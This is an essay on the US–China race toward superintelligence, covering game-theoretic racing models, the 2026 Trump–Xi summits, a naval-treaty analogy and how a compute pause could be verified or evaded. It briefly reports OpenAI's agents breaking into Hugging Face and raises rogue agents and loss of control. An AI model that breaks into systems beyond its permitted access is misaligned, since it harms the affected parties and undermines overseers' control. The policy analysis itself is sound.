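The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In recent surveys, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, while median estimates for extinction itself were often around 5%. But these estimates are of the danger from advanced AI in general. The surveys didn't measure the extra danger that comes from racing instead of pausing, which is the quantity used in the model.

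Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are coming to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful. They cite open letters, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain in 2023. This is good evidence that people are worried but weak evidence about *C*, because a government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still think that losing to its rival would be almost as bad. A president who faces an election within four years may also care more about visible progress than about a disaster that might come later, a complication Roussel and colleagues do not model.

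### What defenders of racing dispute

Defenders of racing can challenge nearly every input to these calculations, beginning with what China will do. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in 2025 that a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence. If China would race anyway, American restraint would achieve little.

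Rendall and colleagues don't think China is racing yet. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the development of nuclear weapons, and they cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that traces the claim that China is racing to superintelligence almost entirely to people associated with the United States. The US government doesn't always act as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. This is reasonable evidence about the present, but it is less reassuring about a future in which AI has become obviously decisive. A country that waits for proof that its rival is racing may start too late.

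How much the winner would gain is also in dispute. If recursive self-improvement turns a few months' lead into years of progress, *W* could be close to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid improvement would also make loss of control more likely. If control were lost, no country would have the advantage. This answer works only if control is hard, so it won't persuade someone who expects alignment to go well.

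Such a person would also put the risk from racing well below 15%. At 5%, two equal countries in Roussel and colleagues' model would prefer a mutual pause only if *C* were above 2.9. That threshold would be even higher without the model's assumption that a less risky race gives a country less extra speed.

Aschenbrenner argues that racing can even make AI safer, because a country with a "healthy lead" can use part of it to work on alignment at the critical moment. But this supports racing only until the country has such a lead, and it depends on the government then choosing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

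Defenders of racing can argue that if nuclear weapons deter China from invading or bombing the United States today, they should also deter it from bombing American data centres. But these defenders often expect superintelligence to make China's nuclear weapons useless. In that case, China would have to choose between attacking while it still had a deterrent and waiting until it had none.

Defenders of racing can reply to the concern about dictatorship by arguing that a Chinese victory would also concentrate power, in a state with fewer checks on its leaders. That is a fair reason to prefer an American victory, but a weaker reason to race if both countries could hold back, because then neither would have to trust a small group with so much power.

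The deepest disagreement is about how much worse extinction would be than defeat. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and some people would risk almost anything to prevent that, a view expressed during the Cold War as "better dead than Red". In Roussel and colleagues' model, a government that thinks a catastrophe is no worse than losing everything to its rival has a *C* of 0. Two equal countries with that view would both race. Even with a *C* of 0, a leader with an 88% chance of winning would prefer to pause if it could be sure that the follower would pause too.

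## Could the United States and China slow down together?

A country willing to pause alongside its rival needs some assurance that the rival will pause too. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and AI came up each time, but nothing they announced limits how fast either country may develop it.

### What the two presidents agreed

| Meeting | Announced result on AI | Left open |
|---|---|---|
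| Beijing, 13–15 May | A planned protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors | The protocol's terms |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A regular AI dialogue, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents count |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and "minimum guardrails" | How either would work |

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the May visit with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic. China's commerce ministry says the two countries then held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

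Both governments published the results of the September summit. The official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced the same two things and added that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though the Chinese list calls it AI. The two militaries also planned a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthrough, but some analysts thought regular contact between officials could stop problems from escalating.

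The incident channel can only work as fast as developers detect incidents. OpenAI took about nine days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, the US government would have had nothing to report to China during those nine days.

Most of what is known about the Shenzhen agreement on military AI comes from Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second phrase is narrower, and might allow a drone to choose a single target by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement seems to go further than Xi's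 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The "minimum guardrails" are even vaguer. Trump told NBC that the two leaders hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

### What each government wants

The US government wants to be warned of AI accidents without giving up its lead. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing models before release. After the meeting, he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

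Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened chip controls again. This time it also targeted the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent advanced chips, which earlier controls had not covered. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders were warm towards each other but did not settle their disputes over chips.

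Chinese leaders speak more favorably of joint AI rules than Trump does. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should keep AI under human control and discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

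A country that is behind in AI gives up little by supporting international rules, especially if it helps to write them and they restrain the leader, so China's support for such rules doesn't show that it wants to slow down and America doesn't. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reported in July that China was catching up, relying on open-source models and setting up a rival body for governing AI. Xinhua's official account of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes a promise of an action plan for "strategic stability" between the countries. The plan could in time cover AI.

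### How China answered the American slowdown debate

Chinese state media treated the September calls for a slower pace mainly as a move against China. In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who warns that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". Amodei had given them grounds for this suspicion because, according to a Reuters report that Chen cites, he wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China. But the article also argues that winning the race would not protect the winner from AI's dangers, which is close to what many American supporters of a slowdown believe.

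Chinese officials were more careful. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would obstruct good global governance. He objected to how Amodei talks about China, but he didn't reject a slower pace in the remarks Chen quotes.

Some prominent Chinese researchers share the safety concern. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western scientists in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That would forbid the most dangerous form of recursive self-improvement. It is hard to tell how much these researchers influence Xi, but an American negotiator would find people in Beijing who already understand the safety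 argument.

### Lead first, or pause first?

Anthropic believes that a large American lead would make Beijing more willing to bargain, as happens in its favourable scenario for 2028. The United States would therefore be in a strong position when it began the last of Amodei's three steps, coordination with authoritarian governments.

Lifland would reverse the order, with the United States pausing AI research first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown can't be enough because making AI safe needs far more time than the American lead allows. If the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because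 he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Whether China would sign an agreement to slow down depends on the terms and on what it expects to happen without one. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and the agreement lasts two years.

| What happens | American lead after two years |
|---|---|
| No agreement, and the lead grows as Anthropic hopes | 12 to 24 months |
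| No agreement, and China keeps pace | 7 months |
| A freeze: both stop where they are | 7 months |
| A common ceiling: both may advance to America's present level | None |

If Beijing shared Anthropic's forecast, a freeze would help China by keeping it from falling another five to 17 months behind. But if Washington believed the same forecast, it would give up those extra months of lead by signing, so it would be less willing to agree unless it feared an accident enough. If Beijing expects to keep pace, a freeze offers it only safety, and Xin's complaint about locking in an advantage is fair. A common ceiling would suit China much better, but the United States would have to give up its whole lead.

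Bessent said China was willing to talk because America was ahead, which is some evidence for Anthropic's view. But those talks concerned non-state actors, and agreeing to stay behind would be a much larger concession for China. China could also respond to a large American lead by putting more money into catching up, as Stalin did in response to the American bomb.

The strongest argument for pausing first is that a pause is more believable than a speech, because the United States would have to give something up. An actual pause would also refute Ma Jihua's prediction that American companies won't really slow down. The sacrifice would be small, since a three-month pause would shorten the American lead by at most three months.

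China would gain from every month of talks, so it would have a reason to prolong them. A pause with a fixed end date would limit this. It would also help if the United States offered China something in return for signing, because a pause combined with tighter chip controls could look like another attempt to hold China back.

Both plans also require an American government that wants a deal, and the current one has shown little interest in limiting its own developers. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026) urged Trump to preserve American leverage on technology instead of trading it for short-term stability. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president could make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president could drop it, which makes it less valuable to China.

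### Cooperating without slowing down

A third group expects no slowdown and wants narrower cooperation. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that neither government can slow down, because Washington fears that China would catch up and Beijing fears that it would fall further behind. But both would suffer if an AI-driven cyber incident spread through shared software and supply chains, so both have an interest in containing it early. The two governments can cooperate on this without trusting each other or sharing frontier models.

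This kind of agreement is the easiest to sign because its benefits don't depend on who is ahead. But Zhang and Du point out that whoever discloses an incident bears the burden and may reveal weaknesses to attackers. An early warning might stop a rogue agent from spreading, but it gives alignment researchers no extra time before more capable models arrive. Narrow cooperation is therefore worth having if the main danger is accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but it is clearly not enough if Lifland is right about superintelligence.

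Comparing tests might also lead the two countries to limit AI development. A limit would need a definition of a dangerous model, and officials who had spent a year comparing tests would at least know what the other side means by the term.

### A treaty between unequal navies

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build battleships. Japan was the weakest of the three, and its navy took up about a third of the national budget. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 large warships, half of them still under construction, if the others made similar cuts.

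The treaty they signed in 1922 stopped nearly all battleship construction for ten years. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, or 60% as much. Japan had wanted 70%, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew it would settle for less. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan safer close to home.

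Anthropic could cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a case in which a weaker power, Japan, accepted a lasting disadvantage because it expected to do worse in an open race. Much of the American leverage came from ships the United States could build but hadn't finished. Lifland could cite Hughes's offer, which was dramatic and expensive, although the United States made it conditional rather than stopping first and hoping the others would follow. Japan also received something it valued besides the limit itself, and no current proposal from Washington offers China anything comparable on AI.

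After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, competition soon moved to cruisers, whose numbers it hadn't limited. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Fourteen years would be a long time in AI, so an agreement that lasted half as long might still be useful. But AI models are much easier to hide than battleships, which take years to build in shipyards that anyone can photograph.

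### What inspectors could count

Inspectors would start with chips. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so each country could declare its stock, and inspectors could compare the declaration with production and sales records and then check serial numbers at random. New chips would be fairly easy to track. Older ones would be harder. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s, so a dishonest government could hide a great many.

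Next they would look for data centres. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so a site with 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can detect the building and its heat, and they could also look for its power supply. A site with 1,000 chips would be harder to find because it would use no more power than a large office building.

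Inspectors would find it hardest to check what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. In pretraining, thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks, while serving customers requires far less traffic between groups of servers. Inspectors could therefore measure this traffic to detect pretraining, or restrict the cables to prevent it. But in reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

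The time needed to cheat depends on the number of hidden chips and the size of the training run. The table assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, and that all the chips work together efficiently. A run of 10^24 operations is about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. A run of 10^27 is closer to what recent frontier models used.

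| Hidden H100s | Time for a run of 10^24 operations | Time for a run of 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

A secret frontier model would therefore need roughly 100,000 hidden chips, or fewer of a newer type. Intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing a site that large, though perhaps not within 9.5 months. In September 2009, Western governments revealed a secret Iranian enrichment plant near Qom, two years after Iran says it began work there. That plant was underground and used much less power than a large data centre, so it was easier to hide. A cheat might be safer misusing a declared data centre than building a secret one, because nobody would be surprised to see the declared one running.

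Algorithmic progress is very hard for outsiders to detect, and it makes every other kind of cheating easier. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, roughly the pace some researchers have estimated, a model that once took 10^27 operations to train would take a twenty-seventh as many after three years. A developer with 10,000 hidden chips could then train it in three and a half months instead of eight years. So a short pause is much easier to verify than the many-year pause Lifland wants. A long pause would also have to restrict research, which would require monitoring a few thousand specialists and protecting any who report violations.

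### Plan A and the draft agreement

Lifland suggests two possible deals. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown. Plan S is Lifland's name for a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Lifland sees both as ways to hold back dangerous AI until researchers know with high confidence how to build it safely.

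The draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. It would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. A group of that size would take about five years to complete a forbidden run, as the table shows. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using today's models.

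For domestic policy, the AI Futures Project instead favours a cap on research compute. An international version of this cap would let AI keep improving slowly, so governments and companies would give up less. But inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each experiment, and two suspicious governments would argue about that constantly. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would mostly have to establish how large a training run is. The treaty is easier to check, but it is also stricter and would halt frontier development almost completely.

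The two proposals also differ in what happens if a country refuses. Plan A's fallback is Plan B, in which the United States stays narrowly ahead and tries to slow China down. This is a weak threat, because the United States already restricts China's access to chips and China would lose little more by refusing. The draft treaty provides for escalating measures against countries that stay outside it and pursue dangerous AI. These measures might work against a small country, but using them against China would bring back the danger of war that the treaty is supposed to reduce.

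China has a particular reason to dislike the draft treaty's limits, which are so far below today's frontier that it couldn't train models to match the ones America already has. The United States would keep the better models and far more compute to run them. To compensate, it could give China access to the best existing American models or sell it more chips for use in monitored data centres. Chips are less dangerous when inspectors know where they are and what they are used for. But the chips may not tempt China much, since Bessent says it has ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy while it tries to develop its own.

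Either country could also expel the inspectors and start training again. With a million H100s, a run of 10^27 operations would take about a month. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China has roughly two million and the United States has many times more, so the United States could advance faster than China if the agreement collapsed. That makes signing safer for Washington but gives Beijing a reason to ask for limits on the number of chips as well as on their use.
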